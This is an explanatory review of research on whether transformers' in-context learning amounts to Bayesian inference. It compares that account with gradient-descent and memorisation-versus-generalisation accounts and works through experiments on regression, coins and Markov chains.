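Every language model, trained or untrained, is Bayesian under at least one prior, so showing that some prior exists does not distinguish one model from another. Multiplying a model's next-token probabilities gives a probability for every sequence. A prior can put all its weight on a single source that generates sequences with exactly those probabilities. The posterior then never changes, and the posterior predictive matches the model exactly.

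The claim that a predictor is Bayesian stops being empty once we say what the latent tasks are. For example, a forecaster who believes that coins even themselves out might give heads a probability of $(\text{tails so far}+1)/(n+2)$ after $n$ flips. The probability of heads, heads, tails is then $\frac12\times\frac13\times\frac34 = \frac18$, while that of heads, tails, heads is $\frac12\times\frac23\times\frac12=\frac16$. Both sequences contain two heads and a tail, so any prior over coin biases would give them the same probability. This forecaster is therefore not a Bayesian about coins of fixed bias.

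This kind of test suits pretrained models, whose priors are unknown. *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (2024) relies on the martingale property in the same way.

The other approach is to fix the prior by training a network on tasks the researcher chose, then compare its forecasts with the exact Bayesian answer. *In-Context Learning through the Bayesian Prism* (2023) noted that many papers had assumed the two match, and tested this across a range of function families. Feder and Urbanke caution that low average loss is not enough to show a match here either. In their coin experiment, having the right prior lowers the loss by less than 0.01 bits per flip, so a predictor with the wrong prior can look almost perfect on average. They therefore keep the training prior fixed, change the source of the test sequences, and check whether the forecasts go wrong in the way that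 prior implies.

Either test becomes uninformative if a defender explains away every failure. Fan, for instance, treats the effect of example order on real transformers as a deviation from the Bayesian ideal that leaves the theory's assumptions intact. That is reasonable for small deviations, since nobody expects a finite network to be exact. But example order changed accuracy by 40% in some of the GINC prompts. If deviations can be that large, calling a model "approximately Bayesian" predicts nothing without a stated limit on the size of the error.

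## Two rival accounts of how models learn from a prompt

The Bayesian account is easier to judge beside its alternatives, two of which have a good deal of evidence behind them. In the first, training gives the network a general learning algorithm, which it runs on whatever examples a prompt contains. The second is a compromise that keeps Bayes' rule but adds that a network with limited capacity may learn a simpler prior than its training data warrant.

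Most of the evidence comes from linear regression, in a set-up used by Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022) in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* For each prompt, they drew a hidden list of 20 numbers, $w$, from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution. They then drew random inputs $x$, each also a list of 20 numbers, and computed each output as $w\cdot x$, the sum of the products of matching entries. The latent task is $w$, and the network must predict the output for a new input after seeing several input–output pairs. The best method is least squares, which chooses the $w$ with the smallest total squared error on the examples.

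### Gradient descent in a forward pass

Gradient descent trains the network by calculating how the loss changes with each weight, then moving all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. In 2022 two groups proposed that a trained transformer updates a small linear model held in its activations in a similar way, while its own weights stay fixed.

In an attention layer, each token produces a query, a key and a value. The layer updates a token by adding up the values of the tokens in the prompt, each weighted by how well its key matches the token's query. Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, showed that this sum can be a gradient step. Take the squared-error loss on $n$ examples:

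$$L(w) = \frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(w\cdot x_i - y_i)^2$$

Starting from $w=0$, one step of size $\eta$ gives $w_1 = \frac{\eta}{n}\sum_i y_i x_i$. The prediction for a new input $x$ is then

$$w_1\cdot x = \frac{\eta}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i\,(x_i\cdot x)$$

Linear attention computes the same sum if each example's key is $x_i$, its value is $y_i$ (scaled by $\eta/n$), and the query is the new $x$. It leaves out the softmax function, which in ordinary attention makes the weights positive and makes them add up to one.

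Suppose the inputs are single numbers and the examples are (1, 2) and (2, 4), which lie on a line of slope 2. A gradient descent step of size 0.3 moves the slope from 0 to 1.5, so the prediction for an input of 3 is 4.5. Attention computes the same prediction directly from the examples, as $0.15\times(2\times1\times3 + 4\times2\times3) = 4.5$. A second layer can take a second step, which moves the slope to 1.875 and the prediction to 5.625, closer to the correct value of 6.

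The construction shows that a transformer can run gradient descent, but not that training will produce one that does. To test this, von Oswald and colleagues trained single layers of linear attention on noiseless problems with ten examples and inputs of ten numbers. The trained layer had the same loss as one step of gradient descent with the best step size. After a correction for scale, its weights matched those in the construction, and averaging the two sets of weights left the loss unchanged. When the inputs were larger than any in training, the layer and gradient descent got worse together. For this single layer, these results are very strong evidence that training produced gradient descent.

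Trained networks match gradient descent less closely when they have more layers. A five-layer network outperformed five steps of plain gradient descent. It matched a variant that also transforms the inputs at every step, after the researchers tuned ten parameters to fit. Networks with ordinary softmax attention matched gradient descent less well.

In *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?* (2022), Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues trained full transformers on problems with eight-number inputs and compared their predictions with those of textbook methods. The closest method depended on the network's depth. A one-layer network was closest to a single gradient step, though not very close. Networks of two to four layers were closest to ridge regression, a version of least squares that favours small weights, and those of eight or more layers matched least squares. In a trained network,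 a probe could recover the least-squares weights from around the twelfth layer, but they were encoded non-linearly, unlike in the hand-built constructions. Zhou and colleagues report that Fu and colleagues found in 2024 that transformers converge at the rate of Newton's method, which is exponentially faster than gradient descent. "Gradient descent" therefore looks too specific even for regression, and it is more defensible to say that these networks run some general regression algorithm.

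### What carries over to pretrained models

All of these networks were trained only on regression prompts. In *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023) object that such results show only that suitable weights exist, while pretraining on text may never produce them. At the size of LLaMA-7B, an open model with 7 billion weights, von Oswald's construction would need key and query matrices in which more than 99.99% of the entries are zero, which is far sparser than the real matrices.

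The sparsity argument is weaker than it looks because, as von Oswald and colleagues point out, only the product of the key and query matrices matters. One can multiply the key matrix by any invertible matrix and undo this in the query matrix, which lowers the share of zeros to about half without changing what the layer computes. Shen and colleagues have a better objection, based on how real models behave. The order of examples doesn't affect gradient descent on a whole batch, but it does change LLaMA-7B's answers. They also found that putting examples in the prompt changes the model's output probabilities differently from fine-tuning on them. They conclude that the equivalence between in-context learning and gradient descent is an open hypothesis. Zhou and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Deutch and colleagues that found only a weak correlation between the two.

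Every transformer does gradient descent on its prompt in some sense, but saying so is informative only if we name the loss in advance. *Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025) proves that a transformer block gives the same output with a prompt as it would without one after a particular change to its weights. As the prompt grows token by token, we can write these changes as a sequence of gradient steps. The result holds for any prompt and even for an untrained network because, as Dherin and colleagues explain, any sequence of additive changes is gradient descent on *some* loss. The claim that every predictor is Bayesian under some prior is similarly uninformative unless we name the prior in advance. Dherin and colleagues recover the least-squares loss exactly only for linear attention with weights chosen by hand.

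More recently, Kaneko and Baldwin (2026) extended the idea to prompts that contain a model's earlier outputs and their scores. In *In-Context Learning as Implicit Policy Gradient*, they show that attention can form a reward-weighted sum like that of REINFORCE, a standard method for learning from rewards, though the match is exact only under simplifying conditions. In real language models, they found that attention weights correlate strongly with the scores and that outputs shift towards the high-scoring examples. But a model that inferred from the prompt what makes an output good might well behave the same way.

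### Why both accounts can give the same answer

Suppose now that the outputs are noisy. Let each entry of $w$ have a Gaussian prior with mean 0 and variance $\tau^2$, and let the noise be Gaussian with variance $\sigma^2$. By Bayes' rule, the posterior is

$$P(w\mid \text{examples}) \;\propto\; \exp\!\Big(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_i (y_i - w\cdot x_i)^2 \;-\; \frac{1}{2\tau^2}\|w\|^2\Big)$$

where $\|w\|^2$ is the sum of the squared entries of $w$. The first term comes from the examples and the second from the prior. The most probable $w$ is the one that minimises

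$$\sum_i (y_i - w\cdot x_i)^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{\tau^2}\|w\|^2$$

This is exactly what ridge regression minimises, with a penalty of $\sigma^2/\tau^2$ on large weights. The posterior is itself Gaussian, so its peak is also its mean, and predicting with the mean gives the lowest expected squared error. If the rows of a matrix $X$ are the inputs, the solution is

$$\hat w = \Big(X^{\mathsf T}X + \frac{\sigma^2}{\tau^2}I\Big)^{-1}X^{\mathsf T}y$$

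For the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4), with $\tau^2 = 1$ and $\sigma^2 = 0.25$, the ridge regression slope is $10/(5+0.25)$, or about 1.905. The penalty, $\sigma^2/\tau^2 = 0.25$, has the same effect on the slope as adding an example with an input of 0.5 and an output of zero. As the noise goes to zero, so does the penalty, and ridge regression becomes least squares.

Akyürek and colleagues varied the spread of the prior and the noise. In every case, the ridge penalty that best fitted the transformer's predictions was $\sigma^2/\tau^2$. This result is consistent with both the Bayesian account and the view that the network runs a regression algorithm, because gradient descent on the penalised loss also converges to $\hat w$. The Bayesian account describes which answer the network gives, and the algorithmic account describes how it computes that answer, so they conflict only where the learning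 algorithm and the posterior predictive give different answers.

### Varying the number of training tasks

They give different answers when training contains a limited set of tasks. In the experiments above, every training prompt had a new $w$, so the Gaussian was the training distribution. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) instead drew $M$ tasks from the Gaussian once and reused them throughout training. Inputs were lists of eight numbers, prompts had up to 16 examples, and the noise variance was 0.25. Their main network was an eight-layer GPT-2-style transformer trained on 128 million prompts.

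The best predictor for this training set knows the $M$ tasks and considers nothing else. Its estimate is an average of them, weighted by how well each fits the prompt:

$$\hat w = \sum_{i=1}^{M} \pi_i\, w^{(i)}, \qquad \pi_i \propto \exp\!\Big(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_j (y_j - w^{(i)}\cdot x_j)^2\Big)$$

Suppose the training tasks had only two slopes, $-1$ and $1$, and a prompt then contains (1, 2) and (2, 4). The slope of 1 fits badly, but it fits better than $-1$ by a factor of $e^{80}$, so this predictor answers 3 for an input of 3. More examples from the same line will not change this answer. Ridge regression answers 5.71, close to the correct answer of 6.

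With up to about 64 training tasks, the network behaved like the predictor restricted to those tasks. It was nearly optimal on them and poor on new ones. Xie and colleagues' GINC networks, which were trained on five concepts and failed on new ones, fit this pattern. As the number of tasks rose, the network's predictions moved closer to those of ridge regression, and by 32,768 tasks it did as well as ridge regression on new tasks, even those halfway between two training tasks.

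The network could have had a lower training loss by basing its predictions only on the training tasks. To test whether it just needed more training to do this, Raventós and colleagues increased the number of prompts per task. With fewer than about 16,000 tasks, more prompts moved the network towards the predictor based only on those tasks. Between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks the effect reversed, and more prompts moved the network towards ridge regression. A smaller network had a lower threshold, between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks, which did not change when it was trained on eight times as much data.

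The threshold also grew slowly with the size of the problem, from roughly $2^{14}$ tasks for inputs of 8 numbers to $2^{15}$ for 16 and $2^{16}$ for 32. The number of tasks needed to cover the space of possible tasks densely grows exponentially with input size, so the networks were not succeeding on new tasks merely because they had been trained on similar ones.

The minimiser derivation identifies the predictor with the lowest loss, but this result shows that a real network can settle on a different one and stay there through much further training. In this case the failure to reach the minimiser was useful, because it let the network solve tasks it had never seen.

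### Is the network Bayesian under a smoother prior?

A defender of the Bayesian account can reply that the network never had an exact list of tasks. A list of 32,768 tasks contains 262,144 numbers. The network's layers have about 1.6 million weights, so the list might fit, but the network would also have to score every task against the prompt in a single pass. Perhaps it stores an approximate list and does Bayesian inference with that.

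Raventós and colleagues tested a form of this reply. They replaced each training task in the prior with a small Gaussian centred on it, choosing the width that worked best on new tasks. With 8,192 or more training tasks, the network beat this smoothed predictor. This is good evidence against the idea that the network is an ideal Bayesian predictor except that it represents the training tasks imprecisely.

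It does not rule out every smoother prior. The tasks already have variance 1 in each direction, so the clouds make the overall prior too wide. One could compensate by pulling the centres towards zero as the clouds grow. When the centres reach zero, the clouds merge into a single Gaussian of variance 1, for which the Bayesian answer is ridge regression. Some smoothed prior will therefore fit any network past the threshold. But the Bayesian account then loses most of its predictive power, because the prior no longer follows from the training data. "Non-Bayesian" in the paper's title means only that the network departs from the prior defined by its training tasks. We would still need to know why the network ends up with the Gaussian prior.

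### Memorising, generalising and the cost of complexity

*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation that treats a network's output as a mixture of two Bayesian predictors. The *memorising* predictor uses the training tasks as its prior, and the *generalising* predictor uses the distribution those tasks were drawn from. For regression, these are the two predictors that Raventós and colleagues compared.

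Another of their tasks is to predict the next ball from an urn, given the balls drawn so far. The memorising predictor infers which training urn the balls probably came from. The generalising predictor applies Laplace's rule for coins, extended to more than two outcomes, and does not need to store any urns.

The memorising predictor fits the training data better, but it is more complex because it has to contain all the training tasks. Wurgaft and colleagues let the two considerations compete. After $N$ training steps, the log odds in favour of memorising are

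$$\eta = \gamma N^{1-\alpha}\,\Delta L \;-\; \big(K_M^{\beta} - K_G^{\beta}\big)\log 2$$

$\Delta L$ is the generalising predictor's average loss on the training data minus the memorising predictor's. $K_M$ and $K_G$ are the complexities of the memorising and generalising predictors, which the researchers estimate by compressing the code and data each needs. The constants $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ come from fitting the formula to trained networks. The memorising predictor's share of the output is $1/(1+e^{-\eta})$.

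The formula is Bayes' rule applied to training itself, with complexity setting the prior odds and the training data supplying evidence. Early in training the second term dominates and the network generalises. The first term grows with training, so memorising eventually takes over. The crossover comes at

$$N^* = \left[\frac{\big(K_M^{\beta} - K_G^{\beta}\big)\log 2}{\gamma\,\Delta L}\right]^{1/(1-\alpha)}$$

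More training tasks delay the crossover in two ways. They give the memorising predictor more to store, and they shrink its advantage because a long list of tasks starts to resemble the distribution it came from. If $\alpha$ were 0.5, doubling the complexity term and halving $\Delta L$ would make the crossover come 16 times later. So a network with few training tasks should memorise almost at once. One with a moderate number should learn to solve new tasks and then lose the ability, and one with very many may keep it throughout any practical length of training.

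Wurgaft and colleagues found all three patterns in regression, urns and a classification task. Across 72 sets of 11 training runs, the formula explained 97% of the variance in the regression networks' predictions on average and did about as well on the other two tasks. Crossover times grew more than proportionally with the number of tasks, as predicted. Wider networks memorised more, which matches the higher threshold that Raventós and colleagues saw in their larger network. Both results suggest that scale alone may not produce general learners.

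The two groups disagree about what happens past the threshold. Raventós and colleagues found that the network kept getting closer to ridge regression for as long as they trained it. In regression runs with 256 and 512 tasks, Wurgaft and colleagues saw the network approach both predictors, but the memorising one faster, and they expect it to move away from ridge regression eventually. These observations are compatible, and the groups disagree only about what would happen with longer training than either ran. Some of Wurgaft and colleagues' results count against their forecast. With a constant learning rate, the shift to memorising often levelled off before it was complete, which contradicts the formula. Lowering the rate during training prevented this in some runs but not in others.

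The fit is also close partly because the researchers chose tasks where two predictors account for nearly everything. In three of the classification conditions, they had to multiply one complexity estimate by five to make the formula work. In other settings, the two strategies may not be separate competitors. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, trained transformers on a task that the transformers could solve either from the prompt or from associations stored in their weights. The transformers ended up with a hybrid of the two strategies, and learning either strategy seemed to help them learn the other.

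### Where the predictions differ

| | Bayesian inference over the training tasks | A general learning algorithm | A mixture set by fit and complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar task | Settles on the closest training task | Learns it, if the algorithm suits it | Depends on the number of training tasks and the length of training |
| Order of independent examples | No effect | No effect if it uses all examples at once; later ones count more if it takes them in turn | No effect |
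| Long prompt | Error on unfamiliar tasks levels off | Ridge regression keeps improving; gradient descent with a fixed step may not | On unfamiliar tasks, some of the memorising predictor's error remains |

Testing a network on unfamiliar tasks clearly distinguishes the two accounts only when we know what the network trained on. A language model that solves an odd new task may have recombined parts of familiar ones, as the Stanford AI Lab post suggested. Tracking performance on new tasks during training distinguishes the accounts better, since only the mixture account predicts that a network can learn to solve new tasks and then lose the ability with more training on the same data.

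Whether the order of examples affects a model's predictions depends largely on which algorithm the network runs. Both parts of Wurgaft and colleagues' mixture are Bayesian predictors, so they ignore the order of independent examples. Language models use causal masking, which lets each token attend only to earlier ones. According to *A Survey on the Theory and Mechanism of Large Language Models* (2026), the attention construction then becomes *online* gradient descent, which processes one example at a time with a step size that never shrinks.

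Suppose such a learner starts with a slope of 0, has a step size of 0.5, and sees two noisy examples, both with an input of 1 and with outputs of 2 and 4. Each example moves the slope halfway from its current value to that example's output, so the slope ends at 2.5 if the 4 comes last and at 2 if the 2 comes last. Ridge regression with a penalty of 0.25 gives 2.67 in either order. Order effects would therefore support this version of the algorithm only if later examples count for more.

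The learner has the same weakness on long prompts. With those inputs and that step size, its estimate of the slope never becomes more precise than an average of three examples, even after a thousand, whereas the error of a Bayesian with the right prior keeps shrinking as examples are added.

The mixture account makes an odder prediction about unfamiliar tasks, because the weights on its two predictors depend on training and not on the prompt. Suppose the memorising predictor has a weight of 0.3, the true slope is 2 and the closest training task has a slope of 1. The account then predicts that the network's estimate will approach 1.7, not 2, as the prompt grows. A learner that also applied Bayes' rule to the choice between predictors would shift its weight to the generalising one. Wurgaft and colleagues fitted their formula only to prompts from training tasks, on which the memorising predictor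 is right, and left extending it to unfamiliar tasks for later work.

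## How closely trained transformers match the exact Bayesian answer

When training reuses a limited set of tasks, a network can settle on a predictor that is not Bayes-optimal. A cleaner test of the Bayesian account draws a new task for every training sequence from a distribution that the researcher knows. The network then has no list of tasks to memorise, and the researcher can compute the correct forecast after every token. The network's *gap* is its average log loss minus that of the exact Bayesian predictor. (Wakayama and Suzuki's Bayes gap is the same idea for squared error.)

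For coins, the gap is almost too small to measure. Feder and Urbanke's coin networks have two layers and about 117,000 weights each. On coins from each network's own training prior, the gap summed over 256 predictions was 0.0017 bits for the network trained on two kinds of coin and −0.0002 bits for the one trained on uniformly drawn biases. The standard errors are about 0.0014 bits, so neither gap differs reliably from zero. This is why the right prior saved the network almost exactly as many bits as it saved an exact predictor.

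### From a tally to a forecast

Feder and Urbanke propose that a transformer computes such forecasts in two steps. Attention gathers a sufficient statistic, and the feed-forward layers, which process each position separately, turn it into a forecast. For coins, the statistic is the number of heads $h$ in $n$ flips. The prior affects only the second step:

$$\text{uniform prior: } \frac{h+1}{n+2} \qquad\qquad \text{two-coin prior: } 0.2 + \frac{0.6}{1+4^{\,n-2h}}$$

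Three heads and a tail give 0.667 and 0.765, as before.

Attention computes weighted averages, so on its own it yields a proportion and not a count. That isn't enough. Three heads in 4 flips and 75 in 100 are the same proportion, but under the uniform prior the forecasts are 0.667 and 0.745. Feder and Urbanke note that the attention on a marker at the start of the sequence can supply the missing number. Suppose an attention head gives equal weight to the marker and to every flip. With four flips, each weight is 1/5, so three heads receive a total of $a = 3/5$ and the marker receives $b = 1/5$. The feed-forward layers can then compute the uniform-prior forecast as

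$$\frac{a+b}{1+b} = \frac{4/5}{6/5} = \frac23$$

A network trained on the two-coin prior could gather the same two numbers and apply a different function to them.

In a *Markov chain*, the probabilities of the next symbol depend only on the current one, so attention has to select which earlier symbols to count. If the current symbol is A, an attention head can look up what followed each earlier A. Suppose the symbols are A, B and C, and A has been followed twice by B and once by C. Under a uniform prior, each possible successor starts with one pseudo-count, so the forecast is 3/6 for B, 2/6 for C and 1/6 for A. Feder and Urbanke report that Edelman and colleagues found attention heads that do this lookup in trained networks in 2024.

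In *What Should Embeddings Embed?*, Zhang, Li and Griffiths (2024) provide separate evidence that transformers store such summaries. They trained probes on transformers' activations and found that the activations encode the sufficient statistics when the data are independent, and the posterior when the source has hidden states or there is a short list of hypotheses.

Feder and Urbanke call their mechanism a hypothesis, and they did not inspect their own networks' attention. If the mechanism is right, the feed-forward layers learn forecasts only for the tallies that training produces, so a network's forecasts should be less accurate for unusual tallies.

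Their coin tests fit this. They gave the two-coin network sequences in which the probability of heads switched from 0.2 to 0.8 after 128 flips. A hundred flips after the switch, a typical sequence has about 106 heads and 122 tails. The exact predictor with the two-coin prior still assigns almost all its probability to the 0.2 coin, because each tail in excess of the number of heads multiplies the odds for that coin by four. Such an even tally essentially never occurs in training, where 228 flips give about 46 heads or about 182. The network's loss was 0.17 bits per flip below the exact predictor's at this point, the largest difference in that test. The network did better only because it had departed from a prior that was wrong for these sequences. The network trained on all biases, whose training data included every kind of tally, stayed within 0.009 bits of its exact counterpart in the same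 tests.

### Structure that the network has to discover

Feder and Urbanke also trained networks on Markov chains with up to 64 symbols, which have more than one unknown probability, unlike a coin. In these chains, what follows one symbol carries information about what follows others. In one source, each of the 64 symbols stands for a pair, much as a playing card has a rank and a suit. Each part of the pair has eight possible values and changes independently of the other. A learner that uses the pairs has to estimate two 8-by-8 tables of transition probabilities, which contain 112 free numbers in total, while a learner that ignores the pairs has to estimate 4,032. When every training sequence used the same assignment of symbols to pairs, a two-layer network came within 0.009 bits per token of the exact predictor after 1,024 tokens.

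The harder version has 16 symbols and draws a new, secret assignment for every sequence. The exact predictor averages over all 259,459,200 distinct assignments, weighting each by how well it fits the sequence so far. Its total excess loss over a predictor that knows the assignment is at most the base-2 logarithm of that number, or 27.95 bits. The actual excess over 1,024 predictions is 27.50 bits.

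No network of this size can try every assignment. Feder and Urbanke suggest that it instead counts what follows each symbol, compares the counts to see which symbols share a part, and then forecasts. Each step needs the result of the one before, so shallow networks should struggle. Two runs of each size, all trained on 25.6 million sequences, gave these results:

| Predictor | Excess loss per token after 1,024 tokens (bits) | Total gap over 1,024 predictions (bits) |
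|---|---|---|
| Exact Bayesian | 0.038 | 0 |
| Eight layers | 0.040 and 0.040 | 9.6 and 8.5 |
| Four layers | 0.107 and 0.056 | 88.8 and 37.2 |
| Two layers | 0.128 and 0.120 | 99.8 and 98.6 |

A Bayesian predictor that ignores the pairs has an excess loss of 0.124 bits, so the two-layer networks had gained almost nothing from the hidden structure. The eight-layer networks gained nearly all they could from it. Their remaining gap was largest after about 256 tokens, when the evidence has narrowed down the possible assignments but not yet to a single one. The deeper networks were also wider, with 26 million weights compared with half a million, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of depth. The two four-layer runs differ by nearly a factor of two, so chance in training also matters.

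### Four tests beyond the learning curve

A network can have a low average loss even if its prior is wrong, so Feder and Urbanke also worked out how the exact predictor behaves in four other situations and compared trained networks against that behavior.

In the mismatch test, they took a network trained on pairs with a fixed assignment and scrambled the 64 labels. The scrambling stayed the same throughout a sequence, but neither predictor received any warning of it. Both still read each label as its old pair $(r, s)$, whose parts no longer change independently. The exact predictor can fit only two separate tables, so its excess loss never falls to zero, however long the sequence. It approaches

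$$\underbrace{H(r'\mid r) + H(s'\mid s)}_{\text{best separate tables}} \;-\; \underbrace{H(r', s'\mid r, s)}_{\text{true source}}$$

where $r'$ and $s'$ are the next values and $H$ is entropy, the average log loss of the best possible forecast. For one setting of the source, the best pair of tables has a loss of 5.345 bits per token, while a predictor that knows the source has 3.108. The difference is the predicted 2.237 bits, and the network's excess loss after 1,024 tokens was 2.309. Most of the discrepancy comes from stopping at 1,024 tokens, because the exact predictor is itself still at 2.299. The agreement was worse earlier on. After 32 tokens the two-layer network had a gap of 0.209 bits, which four layers cut to about 0.062.

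In the second situation, the source changes after 256 tokens, when the researchers replace one or both transition tables with no signal to either predictor. Since the two parts are independent, replacing both tables should add twice as much loss as replacing one. Replacing one added 0.173 bits to the network's loss at token 1,024, so replacing both should add 0.345 (the figures are rounded). It added 0.350. Because the 0.345 comes from the network's own loss after a single change, this result tests only the doubling, which any predictor that handled the two parts separately and in the same way would show. The comparison with the exact predictor is more informative. Replacing both tables added 0.355 bits to its loss, close to the network's 0.350.

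The other two tests use a source in which all contexts share a preference for certain symbols. When a symbol appears for the first time, the sequence contains no examples of what follows it, but the shared preference still makes some successors more likely. After 64 tokens, using this preference lowers the exact predictor's loss by 0.799 bits relative to a uniform guess, and it lowered the network's loss by 0.793 bits. In a control source without a shared preference, the correct forecast is uniform, and the network's loss was within about 0.0005 bits of that forecast's loss.

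The last test measures the value of copying, which means raising the probability of whatever followed the current symbol earlier. Feder and Urbanke trained one network on ordinary sequences and another on shuffled ones, which could teach it how common each symbol was but not which symbols tended to follow which. The network trained on ordinary sequences did slightly worse when order in the source was irrelevant, as the Bayesian calculation predicts, and better by almost exactly the predicted amount when order mattered.

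| Quantity (bits per token) | Exact Bayesian predictor | Trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Excess loss with scrambled labels, after 1,024 tokens | 2.299 | 2.309 |
| Loss added by replacing both tables, at token 1,024 | 0.355 | 0.350 |
| Saving over a uniform guess on a new symbol, after 64 tokens | 0.799 | 0.793 |
| Saving from the order of symbols, after 64 tokens | 0.262 | 0.263 |

Scrambled labels and changing tables lie outside the training distribution, and even there the networks made the errors that their training prior implies.

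### Bayesian wind tunnels

In *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025) use the term "Bayesian wind tunnels" for tasks with a known posterior and far too many possibilities to memorise. In one task, each sequence has its own random one-to-one matching of 20 inputs with 20 outputs. After 16 pairs, the four remaining outputs are equally likely for the next input, so the exact forecast has an entropy of 2 bits. In another, a five-state hidden Markov model generates the sequence, and the network has to track which state the Markov model is probably in.

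Transformers with about 2.7 million weights came very close to the exact answer on both tasks. The entropy of their forecasts was off by an average of 0.003 bits on the matching task and 0.000075 bits on the hidden Markov task. Different forecasts can have the same entropy, as a 0.2 and a 0.8 chance of heads do, but Agarwal and colleagues also compared the full forecasts. The average KL divergence from the exact answer was about 0.0012 bits for new inputs in the matching task and 0.00016 bits in the hidden Markov task. On hidden Markov sequences two and a half times as long as those in training, the entropy error rose to 0.029 bits, which is still small.

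Both tasks are easier than they sound. There are more than $10^{18}$ possible matchings, but the right forecast only requires tracking which outputs have been used and dividing the probability equally among the rest. In the hidden Markov task, a header at the start of each sequence describes the source's probabilities, so the network has to update its beliefs about the current state but, unlike Feder and Urbanke's networks, does not have to learn the source.

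To find out which parts of the network matter, Agarwal and colleagues trained other designs of roughly similar size. The MLP is a feed-forward network that receives the whole sequence at once. Mamba, like an LSTM, carries a memory from token to token, but the current input controls what it keeps. In a third task, which tested recall, the prompt lists pairs of symbols and the network must supply the second symbol of a pair when given the first.

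| Network | Matching, entropy error (bits) | Hidden Markov, entropy error (bits) | Recall, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.007 | 0.049 | 100% |
| Mamba | 0.010 | 0.024 | 97.8% |
| LSTM | 0.009 | 0.411 | 0.5% |
| MLP | 1.85 | 0.40 | not given |

Mamba comes close to the exact Bayesian answer on all three tasks without attention, so the MLP's failure does not show that Bayesian prediction needs attention. The results fit the view that each task requires a particular statistic and that architectures differ in which statistics they learn to maintain. The LSTM can store a list of used outputs, which only grows, but it did not learn to revise a belief about a changing state at every step. Small differences in the table mean little, because the transformer's hidden Markov error here is about 650 times that of a similar-sized transformer that the researchers had tuned for the task.

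To find out what attention and feed-forward layers each contribute, Agarwal and colleagues also trained simple probes to read the entropy of the exact posterior from the network's activations before and after each component. The probes' readings improved most after the feed-forward layers, which suggests that these layers do most of the numerical computation while attention moves information to where it is used. Attention also matters in the later layers, however. A transformer trained without attention in its top two layers had an error of only 0.0016 bits at the training length but 1.79 bits on the longest sequences.

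### Computing a whole forecast in regression

The gradient-descent constructions for regression produce a single best guess. A Bayesian forecast also needs the right amount of uncertainty. Kang, Lee and Cheng (2026), in *Transformers Can Learn Posterior Predictive Distributions In-Context*, a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, show how a transformer could compute both for *Gaussian process* regression. In this kind of regression, the prior specifies how strongly the function's values at any two inputs should resemble each other. The exact forecast at a new input $x$ is a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and variance $\tau$:

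$$\mu = k^{\mathsf T}(G+\sigma^2 I)^{-1}y \qquad\qquad \tau = \kappa(x,x)+\sigma^2 - k^{\mathsf T}(G+\sigma^2 I)^{-1}k$$

Here $\kappa$ is the similarity that the prior assigns to two inputs, $G$ contains the similarities between examples, $k$ contains the similarities between each example and $x$, $y$ lists the examples' outputs, and $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance. The prediction's variance is highest when there are no examples and falls as more examples lie near $x$.

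Both formulas apply the same operation, once to $y$ and once to $k$. In Kang and colleagues' construction, each attention layer performs one step of an iteration, closely related to gradient descent, that approaches both answers together. A small feed-forward network then converts the mean and variance into probabilities for a row of bins. The total error is at most of the order of

$$e^{-(1-\rho)L} + \delta + \frac1C + \varepsilon$$

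for $L$ attention layers and $C$ bins, where $\rho$ is between 0 and 1 and is larger when the iteration converges slowly, $\delta$ is the feed-forward network's error, and $\varepsilon$ is the probability of an outcome beyond the bins. More layers shrink the first term exponentially, but more bins shrink the third only in proportion to $1/C$.

The construction also explains why prompts longer than those in training can cause large errors. Suppose that every example has an input of 1 and an output of 2, and that each layer changes the estimated slope by 0.01 times the sum of the errors. With 100 examples, one layer moves the slope from 0 to the correct value of 2. With 300 examples, it moves the slope to 6, and the next layer moves it to −6. Ordinary softmax attention avoids this because its weights add up to one, so it averages the errors instead of summing them. Kang and colleagues trained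 networks on prompts of 64 to 128 examples and tested them on prompts of 40 to 200. Outside the training range, networks with normalised weights stayed accurate, but errors rose sharply in networks without them.

Kang and colleagues stress that this is an existence result, which does not prove that ordinary training finds the same method. In their experiments, the trained networks kept much of the construction's pattern of zero weights, which is only partial evidence that it does. Like ridge regression, the construction is a learning algorithm that produces the Bayesian answer, and here that answer includes the uncertainty.

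### Uncertainty about the kind of rule

When a prompt leaves open both what kind of rule produced it and the rule's details, a Bayesian learner averages over both. Panwar, Ahuja and Goyal tested this in *In-Context Learning through the Bayesian Prism*, using linear regression on lists of ten numbers. The first entry of the hidden list $w$ was 3 in one family of tasks and −3 in the other, and the remaining entries came from a standard bell curve in both.

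For example, suppose $w$ has two entries and the only example has input (0.2, 2) and output 1. If the first entry of $w$ is 3, the second must be 0.2, and if the first is −3, the second must be 0.8. Under a standard normal distribution, 0.2 is about 1.35 times as likely as 0.8, so the posterior probabilities are 0.574 and 0.426. For a new input of (1, 0), the Bayesian prediction is $0.574\times3 - 0.426\times3$, or about 0.45. A learner that picked the more likely family before solving the problem would predict 3.

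The trained transformer's errors almost exactly matched those of the Bayesian average at every prompt length. The researchers also asked the transformer for predictions on 20 inputs and solved the resulting equations for the $w$ its answers implied. This $w$ matched too. The transformer's answers therefore show no sign of a separate stage that recognises the task before solving it.

Panwar and colleagues found that a transformer's preference for simple functions also depends on its training data. They trained transformers on sums of waves. The transformers preferred low frequencies when these were more common in training, but showed no preference when all frequencies were equally common. The bias came from the training distribution rather than the architecture.

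Transformers did not match the exact Bayesian answer on families of functions that were absent from training. With enough variety in training, they learned some of these families from the prompt, which a Bayesian predictor with the training prior would not do. In some runs they gained this ability early and lost it later, the same pattern that Wurgaft and colleagues found with a limited number of training tasks.

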